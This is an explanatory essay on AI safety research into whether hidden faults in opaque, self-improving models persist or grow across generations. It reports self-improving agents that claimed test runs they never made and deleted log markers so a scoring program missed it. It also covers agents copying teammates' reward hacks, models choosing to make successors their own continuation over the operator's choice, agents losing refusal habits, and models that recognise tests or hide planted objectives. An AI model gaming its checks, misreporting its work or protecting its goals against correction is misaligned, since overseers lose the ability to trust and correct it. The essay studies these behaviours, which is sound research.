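Their case against relying on tests alone is strong. OpenAI and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also give a model a back door that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

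The guarantee can cover a whole system that has an opaque AI as one of its parts. For example, suppose an AI operates the inlet of a water tank that is ten metres deep. According to the world model, the water rises by at most half a metre per minute while the inlet is open and doesn't rise while it is shut. A simple device checks the level every minute and, if it is above 9.5 metres, keeps the inlet shut until the next check. If the tank isn't overflowing at one check, it can't overflow before the next, because a level of 9.5 metres or less rises by at most half a metre and a higher level doesn't rise. So if the water starts below ten metres, the tank will never overflow, however the AI operates the inlet, and proving this doesn't require anyone to examine the AI's weights.

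This is an important qualification to the pessimistic argument, because a proof of safety need not be about the opaque part. The approach works for the tank because the danger is easy to state and one valve controls it. Most objections to guaranteed safe AI are doubts about how far the approach extends beyond such cases.

One doubt is that the world model may omit a real danger. If the tank's model leaves out rain, a heavy storm could make the tank overflow with the inlet shut, and the proof would still be valid because it covers only the model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that bears on safety and to exaggerate the danger where people are unsure. An engineer can do this for a tank by adding a generous allowance for rain, but it is much harder for an AI that designs proteins or negotiates with people. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal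 Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things, and that the most serious threats from AI involve physical systems too complex to model accurately enough.

Writing the specification is also difficult. A rule against overflowing wouldn't stop the AI from poisoning the water. A general rule against harming people would need formal definitions of harm and causation that still allowed a surgeon to cut a patient open. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that both are hard to formalise, and suggest using several specifications or learning a range of them from data. But if the learned specification is itself a neural network, the guarantee depends on another system that people can't read.

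The problem is harder in a takeoff, because the AI's output is then the weights of its successor. A checking device would have to determine whether those weights were safe, which requires a proof about a large network.

Researchers can prove some things about networks. One method starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates each unit's range of possible outputs, layer by layer. Suppose two units both pass on the same input *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. But if the method keeps only the range of each unit, it loses the information that the two are equal and gives a range of −1 to 1. That range is correct but wider than necessary, and the excess tends to grow with every layer. An exact method can instead consider every combination of units being on or off, but 300 units already have more combinations than there are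 atoms in the observable universe.

Clever algorithms avoid most of these combinations. The bigger obstacle, which even unlimited computing power would not remove, is that nobody can yet express "this model has no hidden trait that would matter after ten more generations" as a property of weights. People can do this for some other requirements, such as that small changes to a picture should not change the label a network gives it.

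### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, proving code correct took too much work for most software, let alone AI. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of under 10,000 lines, spent about 20 person-years proving that its code meets its specification.

Proofs written by people can also be wrong. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* concludes from mostly anecdotal evidence that serious errors are common in published mathematics, though flawed proofs are more common than false claims. Such errors limit how confident people can be about very rare events. If one published proof in a hundred had a fatal flaw, no such proof could by itself justify putting the chance of disaster at 10⁻¹¹.

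A proof checker removes most of this problem. Lean, one of the most popular, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, and a fairly small piece of code does the final checking. An opaque AI can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust it or understand its argument, as long as the checker is correct.

AI can now write machine-checked proofs for hard problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and wrote its proofs in Lean. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. By 2026 AI systems were also writing machine-checked proofs of new research results.

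If AI can write hard mathematical proofs, verifying ordinary software should take far less work. Companies could prove that the code controlling access to their model weights matches its specification, or that a training program used the data listed in its log. Both would make it harder for an AI to interfere with its successor's development without anyone noticing.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help people decide what to prove. Suppose an engineer asks an AI to prove that the water tank is safe, and the AI proves that the level sensor will never show more than ten metres. Lean would accept a correct proof of this, even though jamming the sensor would be enough to make it true. Someone has to read the theorem and notice that it is about the sensor, not the water. As AI writes more proofs, people spend less time checking arguments but have more theorems to read, some of them long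 and technical. A sound checker would reject any proof of a false theorem, but an AI with a hidden trait might still prove a misleading theorem that a tired engineer accepts.

### Tests in place of proof

People who build self-improving programs have mostly given up on proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced the proof with benchmark tests. They consider proof impossible in practice, partly because the language model inside the program is opaque. For example, whether extra tools help a coding agent depends on how its model was trained, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

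The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have had few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
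3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with ten and going on to more if it looks promising.
4. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Keeping weaker agents in the archive matters because a change that brings no benefit now may make a better one possible later. Evolution works similarly, which is why the name includes "Darwin".

After 80 cycles, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long texts and a form of peer review. The system also outperformed a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and another that always built on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive. The first comparison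 is stronger evidence of self-improvement, because it suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements.

But the language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench runs, did not change. Only the Python code around it changed, and people can read that code, so the self-improvement was fairly transparent even though the model was opaque. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could also rewrite their own training scripts, which would make the changes themselves opaque.

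The tests are also much weaker evidence than a proof. The version of SWE-bench that they used has 500 tasks, and by the same 3/*N* rule, even an agent that solved all of them could fail on about 0.6 percent of similar tasks. That is fine for improving a coding agent, where an occasional bad change just gets a low score, but not if one bad change could do permanent harm.

The method assumes that an agent which scores better on coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent with a high score may still have disappointing descendants. Their system instead judges an agent by estimating how well its whole line of descendants will do. This is a better guide to future progress, but it is still a statistical estimate of performance and does not measure whether the agents' goals stay the same.

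A more worrying problem with benchmarks is that a gap between the measure and the real aim can steer self-improvement off course, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an earlier example. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they had not, and then relied on the imaginary results. The researchers tried using the system itself to solve this. They put special markers in the logs so that a scoring program could tell real tool use from invented tool use, and they rewarded agents for inventing less. Some agents removed the markers, against their instructions, and the scoring program then found nothing wrong.

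The researchers discovered what had happened because the archive records every change to an agent's code, and the deletion of a marker is easy to see in a few lines of Python. If training had taught a model to make its false claims harder to detect, the change would have been spread over its weights, where no one could have read it.

Zhang and colleagues also kept parent selection and archive maintenance outside the agents' control. Newer designs have begun to relax such limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents, in which the modification procedure can itself be modified, and Jiang Zhang and colleagues describe the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. Changing an evaluator can affect how the system judges every later change. Yudkowsky considered statistical testing unsuitable for roughly this kind of change, where a single mistake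 could alter the system's goals.

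## Whether hidden traits grow from one generation to the next

Without proofs, some faults will probably get into the systems that help build later ones. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that those faults pass to later generations and get worse. Theorists have given reasons to expect at least three different outcomes, and since 2025 researchers have begun to test them on real models.

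### Preservation, drift and repair

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from modification. For example, if an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible lets somebody change this goal, its future self will make fewer paperclips, so the change is a mistake by its present standards. For the same reason, it would want any successor it builds to share the goal. Bostrom called this goal-content integrity and expected it of AIs with a wide range of final goals.

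The argument assumes that the AI judges the future by the goal it has now. An AI that judged each future by the goal it would have by then might prefer to switch to an easier goal. But if Omohundro is right, a hidden goal stays the same from one generation to the next, and the AI resists people who try to correct it. That could be bad even if the hidden goal doesn't grow, because each successor would pursue it with more ability.

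Goals might instead drift because an AI lacks the skill to copy them exactly. How far they drift depends on the kind of error. Random errors partly cancel, so after a hundred generations the typical distance from the original goal is about ten times (the square root of 100) the size of a single error. If every error points the same way, the distance is a hundred times the size of a single error. If each generation also enlarges the errors it inherits, the distance grows faster still.

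Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a more hopeful possibility. In a passage quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, he accepts that an AI with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences might pass the distortion on, and that later AIs might distort them further. But a corrigible AI, meaning one that wants to help people correct it, "prefers to build other agents that share the overseer's preferences". It can do this even if its own preferences are slightly wrong, because it knows that the overseer would want its successor to get them right. Christiano compares the result to a basin, where a marble released anywhere inside rolls to the bottom. The makers of the first AI would only have to get it close enough to what the overseer wants for later AIs to correct the remaining errors.

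A simple equation covers all of these possibilities:

*x*(next) = *gx* + *e*

Here *x* is the size of a fault, *g* is the factor by which each generation multiplies the fault it inherits, and *e* is the new error it adds. Under perfect preservation, *g* is 1 and *e* is 0. Repair means that *g* is below 1, and it doesn't require flawless copying. If each generation removes half of the inherited fault and adds 0.01, the fault levels off at 0.02. If *g* is 1, the same additions add up to 0.5 after fifty generations. If *g* is above 1, as in the earlier example of a trait that grew 1.5-fold, the fault grows faster with each generation.

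Critics doubt that a willingness to be corrected is enough to keep *g* below 1. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. A corrigible AI won't interfere with that work, but somebody still has to do it, and in an opaque system the problems are hard to find and understand. Corrigibility is also a disposition, so it could drift too.

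### A fondness for cats, in lists of numbers

Models now learn a great deal from other models. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that in some documented cases, over 98 percent of the data for alignment training came from models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that such data can carry a trait even when they seem to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in several variations. The basic version has four steps:

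1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" far more often than the original model did.

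Students can inherit misalignment in the same way as harmless preferences, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

A proof by Cloud and colleagues makes the result less mysterious. In outline, suppose the student starts with weights *w* and the teacher's weights are *w* + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about *J*δ, where *J* is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One step of training towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by about η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this change and δ is:

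δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so a small step moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, whatever the data are about. This requires both models to have started from *w*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the trait does not pass to the student if the two started from different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect mainly to a fixed shift in internal activity, which the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

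Subliminal learning can fail even between copies of one model. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that needs fewer resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. With a medium-sized addition, the student of a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent for the original model. With a very small addition, it did so in only 1 percent, and when the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Every training prompt began with a standard line identifying the model as Qwen, from Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers left that line out of the test, the 50 percent rate fell to 13 percent.

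Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of the training method. That conclusion may be too reassuring about commercial systems. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they trained OpenAI's models through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works. Starting each new model from new random weights would probably block transmission through numbers, but repeatedly refining copies of the same base model might not. Some traits may also pass between different architectures through ordinary language.

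In these experiments, traits pass from teacher to student, usually with some loss, and opacity hides the transfer. Someone could read every number in the training data without finding any sign of wolves. But anyone who thinks to ask the student about animals can easily find the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also offers a method for discovering and preventing the transfer without knowing the trait in advance. The method looks for a change to the student's weights that recurs across different sets of training data.

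### Ten generations of owls

One round of training can't show whether a trait grows. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran ten rounds. They trained three copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 90 short exchanges that favoured owls. Each of these teachers then wrote 30,000 number lists. The researchers filtered the lists and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those that passed, and this copy wrote the lists for the next generation. Only the first three teachers were trained on text about owls. To test each model, the researchers asked it 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each.

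The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6 percent of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The original model didn't mention owls in any of its 300 answers. After the first step, the trait shrank by about a tenth per generation on average, and the losses got smaller over time.

The researchers also found the direction in which training had shifted the teachers' internal activations and measured how far each student's activations had moved in that direction. The tenth generation still showed more than half of the teachers' shift. If the trend continued, the hundredth would show about 45 percent of it.

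These measurements disagreed when the researchers left out the standard opening line. The tenth-generation students then mentioned owls in none of their 180 answers, although the internal measure was still positive on every question. To check that the internal measure was meaningful, the researchers took the difference in activity between a tenth-generation student and the original model and added it to the original model's activity. The original model began mentioning owls in about 19 percent of its answers, even without the opening line.

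A tester who used the wrong prompt would therefore have concluded that the trait was gone. The researchers found it by reading the model's internals, but only because they had the teachers and knew what to look for. Developers searching for an unknown trait would have neither advantage. However, control theory only requires people to see the traits that grow, and this one was fading.

Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because an unusually large share of the teacher's lists passed the filter. A fourth teacher wrote mostly words, so few of its answers passed and its students never picked up the trait. The reported rates therefore describe three successful lineages and may not be typical.

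In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied traits that were visible in the training data. They gave each model one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, misanthropy and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). In each later round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's outputs. Another AI scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and they counted the trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later.

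Most traits held steady or faded. When the models learned from documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In one chat experiment, optimism grew if the first model learned from 24 examples but almost vanished within six rounds if it learned from 26. The growth did not recur in any of ten repeats with different random numbers. Models whose traits grew also tended to break down, and one of the most optimistic ended up writing little except lucky emojis. But with enough data, a mystical way of talking lasted for at least 20 rounds.

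Few other studies follow a trait through several generations. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a political bias grew as GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was repeatedly trained on its own articles. None of these experiments follows a leading model through a series of successors it helped build.

### How a trait can grow

Roe and colleagues did find one reliable way to make traits grow, using direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely. The researchers always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the original model's, to imitate users who like each new version better. They then trained the latest model further instead of starting from a fresh copy. In most set-ups optimism increased or held steady from round to round, and in some runs it became extreme. The answers usually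 stayed coherent, though their sentences became much shorter.

A fresh copy trained to imitate its predecessor can do little more than reproduce the trait, and usually loses some of it. Under continual preference training, by contrast, each model starts with all of its predecessor's optimism, and training then moves it further from the original model. When the researchers restarted from the original model before every round, the growth mostly stopped.

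Companies already update models using people's preferences. If users like flattery, repeated updates could make a model increasingly sycophantic. Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds of updates build on one another. The traits in their experiment were easy to see, so opacity did not contribute to their growth. But raters could reward a trait without recognising it. For example, they might credit a model with being cautious when it is deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

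A trait can also spread because of how people choose between models. Suppose 1 percent of candidate models are deceptive, and a deceptive candidate is 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to pass the tests and become a parent of the next generation. The odds that a model is deceptive then grow by a factor of 1.5 each generation, and deceptive models are the majority by generation 12. This happens even if no model is more deceptive than its parent.

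*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) explores this kind of selection in simulated populations of models. Most strategies for selecting good models ended with deceptive ones that scored well but had poor values. Only a combination of improving evaluators and adapting the tests significantly improved the models' scores, honesty and true values all together. The simulation doesn't show how common deceptive candidates are in a real company. It does identify a way opacity would matter a great deal, since the deceptive models win only because the tests can't distinguish them from honest ones.

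Training a model on its own judgements can fix one fault while making another worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers gave models bad habits, had them label new examples using methods meant to make their answers more consistent, and trained them on the labels. Some methods reduced cheating on tasks in 80 percent of runs, and some reduced broader misalignment in about three quarters. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. This was only one round of training, but it suggests that a model may have a different *g* for each trait.

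### From a narrow fault to a broad one

A fault can also spread to new parts of a model's behaviour within a single round. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. When they asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

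An expert could have spotted the bad code in the data but would have had little reason to expect such broad consequences. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly explains them by tracing the misalignment to internal patterns, associated with a kind of character, that the model had before it saw any insecure code. Removing those patterns throughout training prevented the misalignment completely, but removing them from a model that was already misaligned got rid of only about a third of it.

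That is a success for interpretability, but it may not last. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) also blocked emergent misalignment from inside a model. The block held for one pass through the training data, but the misalignment came back when training continued.

In a takeoff, this would be a reason to worry about small faults in the data that one model writes for another. A model that habitually writes careless code might produce a successor with much worse problems. But a fault that broadens in one step won't necessarily keep growing. Roe and colleagues followed misalignment, among other traits, through several rounds, and it too mostly faded or held steady when fresh copies learned from the outputs.

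### Agents that lose safe habits

Some agents already improve themselves by retraining on problems they set themselves, saving lessons from past work or writing their own tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that these processes can erode safe behaviour, and called this misevolution.

In one experiment, a model invented coding problems and learned from its attempts to solve them. Researchers tested its response to harmful requests every ten training steps, and the model became gradually less safe over 200 steps. In another experiment, an agent that operated a computer at first refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training itself, it followed the instructions and clicked on the websites.

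A larger agent became less cautious without any change to its weights. It worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. When it could use these notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

A likely reason is that the agents got credit for completing tasks and none for staying safe. Successful shortcuts also turned into habits. In one test, a medical agent's records showed that reassuring patients had earned good ratings. When a patient reported being shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues found that several leading models followed misleading records like these in more than 60 percent of cases. A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), examines the same problem in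 agents that save highly rated interactions and look them up later.

The retraining experiments are some of the clearest evidence of a fault growing over successive changes. The agents became less cautious, but there is no sign that they acquired goals of their own. Standard safety tests tracked the decline in caution, and the larger agent's notes were in plain English, so opacity didn't hide the fault.

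Gradual decline is still easy to miss if developers compare each version only with the one before. If each version's refusal rate for harmful requests is one percentage point lower than the last, an alarm set for a three-point drop won't go off, even as the rate falls thirty points over thirty versions. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improvement, therefore measures how far each version has moved from the first. This helps only with traits developers know how to measure.

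### Cheating among colleagues

AI companies increasingly have many agents work together, so a fault can also spread between models of the same generation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade them from writing code specifically to pass that test, but they could report the test as faulty.

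Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

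Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread, to 11 percent of agents in the next round and 30 percent three rounds later. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule.

This cheating counts as spread among peers rather than inheritance between generations, because the models' weights never changed. It also passed poorly from an agent to its replacement. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

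The cheating also did not depend on opacity. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents who saw a cheat along with the reviewer's verdict still cheated. The timing of a correction mattered more. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it had.

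If a company trained its next model on work that the system's automatic check had accepted, the model could learn to cheat in ways the check had failed to catch. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misalignment.

### When the parent has a say

In most of these experiments, the parent model only produces data or examples, but Omohundro and Christiano were thinking of an AI that decides what its successor should be like. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked models to make that decision in imaginary scenarios.

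Hao and Ho first trained copies of five openly available models on 1,200 short exchanges about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the copy, "I" meant the model's weights, the running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. The exchanges contained no wishes or recommended actions. They then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and would soon retire. The model could train the successor as a continuation of itself, train it to put the old model's instructions ahead of the operator's, or train it to follow the operator.

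Models without the special training chose the operator 96 percent of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose the operator 41 to 46 percent of the time, and chose to make the successor their continuation 43 to 48 percent of the time. Reading the training data would have given little warning, because a plain statement of a model's identity doesn't look like an instruction to preserve the model.

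The results also depended on the choices available. When a scenario had no option to hand the successor to the operator, even the models without special training gave it their own preferences 98 percent of the time. The models only answered multiple-choice questions and didn't build anything. Their answers suggest that today's models protect their goals less consistently than Omohundro's argument would imply, but that fairly ordinary training could make them protect their goals more.

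In June 2026, Anthropic described two possible futures. In one, the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. In the other, models are aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find alignment solutions that people haven't. They might also be wise enough to stop development if they couldn't find any.

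The experiments support the first scenario only under certain conditions. Traits that pass through data to a fresh copy usually hold steady or fade, so the second premise is too strong as a general claim about inheritance. But traits do grow when training keeps pushing a model in the same direction, when self-improvement neglects safe behaviour, and probably when tests favour models that hide their faults. A company under pressure to improve its models quickly might create all three conditions.

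The volume of automated research, like that of AI-written code, could leave people understanding misalignment less well. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates that 10,000 AI researchers could produce about a trillion tokens of text a day (a token is a word or part of one). A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that text.

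Anthropic has early evidence for the second scenario. It asked a group of Claude agents to work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's after training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in a combined 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

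Lermen doubts that such successes will keep up with progress in AI capabilities, because honesty and corrigibility, like good explanations, are hard to score. If new models arrive faster than better ways to correct them, *g* could rise above 1 even if each model sincerely tries to help. Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which of the two futures they are in.

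## Steering an opaque system from outside

People who can't read a model's weights can still choose what it learns from, test how it behaves and limit how quickly they replace it with a stronger one. The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that this kind of control can't keep up with a takeoff.

### Controlling what goes in

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) asked how people could reduce the danger from AI in almost exactly the situation the pessimist fears. He assumed that AI can already improve itself rapidly, that its contents are "effectively opaque", that people will use it anyway because it is so profitable, and that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent.

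His main idea was to separate an AI's ability to learn from what it has learned. In the situation he assumed, one AI can rewrite another to make it better by some measure. That measure would normally be intelligence, but people could choose compactness instead. The AI's job would then be to produce the smallest system it can that still passes a broad set of tests of learning ability. "MDL" stands for minimum description length, roughly the number of bits in the shortest full description of a system. The proposal has four steps:

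1. People have the AI compress the learner. A Chinese dictionary takes up a lot of bits, and no learner needs one in advance because people can supply it later, so compression removes it. It also removes most of history and biology, along with any detailed plan for acting in the world, since such a plan has to contain facts about the world.
2. They meter its knowledge. They teach copies of the nearly empty learner from material they have chosen and audited, so one copy might become an expert in aerodynamics without learning any politics.
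3. They restart it from a checkpoint, or saved state, before each task. It then can't build up information from one task to the next.
4. They combine the specialists. In Drexler's example, an engineering system, one program discusses the customer's needs and others generate, simulate and score designs. The program that understands human language does none of the engineering.

None of this requires interpreting the weights. Drexler considered the objection that a hostile AI might entangle a plan with machinery the learner needs. He replied that the compressing AI could build new, simpler machinery for the same job, and that people can discard a needlessly complex structure without understanding it.

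Compression offers less protection against a hidden trait that takes few bits to describe. A plan to seize particular data centres has to include many details about them, but a general tendency to acquire computing power might take very few bits, and it could even survive compression because it helps the learner pass its tests.

Metering also has a weakness, because a clever learner can infer things that nobody taught it. Drexler conceded that how much a learner can infer from everyday knowledge may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". But starting with a fresh learner should give some protection against subliminal learning, which seems to depend on the teacher and student starting with the same weights.

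The scheme relies on self-improvement arriving before dangerous agency, so that the AI isn't yet working against the people who compress and restrict it. General-purpose models have largely reversed that order. OpenAI's agents broke into another company before any AI could build its successor alone. Companies already have a compact learner, as Drexler noted. If the code that trains a model takes up 400 kilobytes, GPT-3's weights, at two bytes each, are almost a million times larger. But companies train this learner on a large share of everything people have written, because that has been the most successful way to make a capable model. The models that now lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research therefore also know about politics, computer security and the ways people test AI.

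Drexler allowed for this possibility and suggested that people could go back to an early, harmless checkpoint and develop self-improvement again by a safer route. Companies could probably do so, but nobody has shown that a system with such restricted training would be good at AI research. A company that went back while its rivals continued could also lose its lead.

Part of the scheme is nevertheless in everyday use. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so each new conversation starts from the same state. Agents that keep notes between tasks weaken this safeguard. The coding agent, for example, became less cautious after reading its own advice.

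Drexler wrote that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into a system with dangerous abilities that none of them had alone. He hoped the techniques would provide more time, and that people could use the specialists to work on controlling superintelligence.

### What tests leave open

Companies that build general models rely much more on testing the models' outputs, but many different goals can produce the same test results. Suppose a model can face fifty kinds of situation and behaves either well or badly in each. If it behaves well in the twenty that testers try, it could still behave in 2³⁰, or about a billion, different ways across the other thirty.

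Most of those patterns would be bizarre, and testers can reasonably expect a model to behave similarly in similar situations. But "behave well" and "behave well when someone may be checking" are both simple patterns, and a model following either one would produce the same results on any test it recognises.

The value of a clean test record depends on how often the model mistakes a test for real use. Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a harmful goal that it hides whenever it recognises a test. If each test independently has a 10 percent chance of fooling such a model into revealing that goal, the model will pass all of twenty tests only 12 percent of the time. Twenty passes should then lower the testers' estimate from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent. If each test has only a 1 percent chance of fooling the model, the same twenty passes should lower the estimate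 only to about 8.3 percent.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a goal that a model was hiding. They trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid revealing what it was doing. It also exploited flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models, whatever users wanted.

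Four teams that didn't know the model's objective had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective.

The successful teams used a mix of sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour. The result is encouraging for developers, who have this access to their own models, but less so for an outside tester who has only the finished product. It doesn't show how much access to the weights would have helped without the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. If a trait had been passed to the model through lists of numbers, the training data would contain no such documents.

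The teams also had good reason to think the model had a hidden objective. A company checking an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is one, so it has to decide when to stop looking. Later in 2025, Anthropic built AI agents to carry out audits like this one. A single agent found the planted objective in 13 percent of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 percent. Automated audits can run far more often than human ones, but at those rates an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden objective.

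### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is already interfering with safety testing. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. According to the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, Apollo often saw the model say that it was being tested, and therefore didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model but thought that Anthropic's process for such decisions was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for the next major version.

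A model can recognise a test without hiding anything, since many tests are plainly artificial and an honest model might point this out. Evaluators need to know whether it would have acted differently if it hadn't recognised the test. Anthropic studied this in 2025 by suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Here, reading part of the model made behavioural tests more informative, even though nobody can read the whole of it.

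Developers can also make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work. If a model can't tell tests from real work, it will behave well most of the time, even if it is disposed to do so only when it thinks someone may be watching. The danger is then concentrated in the rare situations where the model can be confident that nobody is checking, which are also the hardest for testers to imitate.

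Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicts that more capable models will become more aware of both evaluation and training, and that today's main methods of auditing alignment will work less well. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes this prediction from a November 2026 proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

### Giving the safety research to AI

If checking models gets harder as they improve, people may need AI to help invent better checks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one plan for this. Developers first build agents that can run safety experiments, and confirm that these agents aren't secretly working against them. They then use the agents to build a detailed case that the next generation is safe, and gradually automate more of the research. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, people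 hand them the main responsibility.

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which Claude agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap and two people closed 23 percent, was a small trial of this idea. The weaker model in it stands in for people, and the stronger one for an AI more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a teacher with half a billion weights label the training examples for a student with four billion. They calculated each method's score as follows, where the ideal score is that of a student trained on correct answers:

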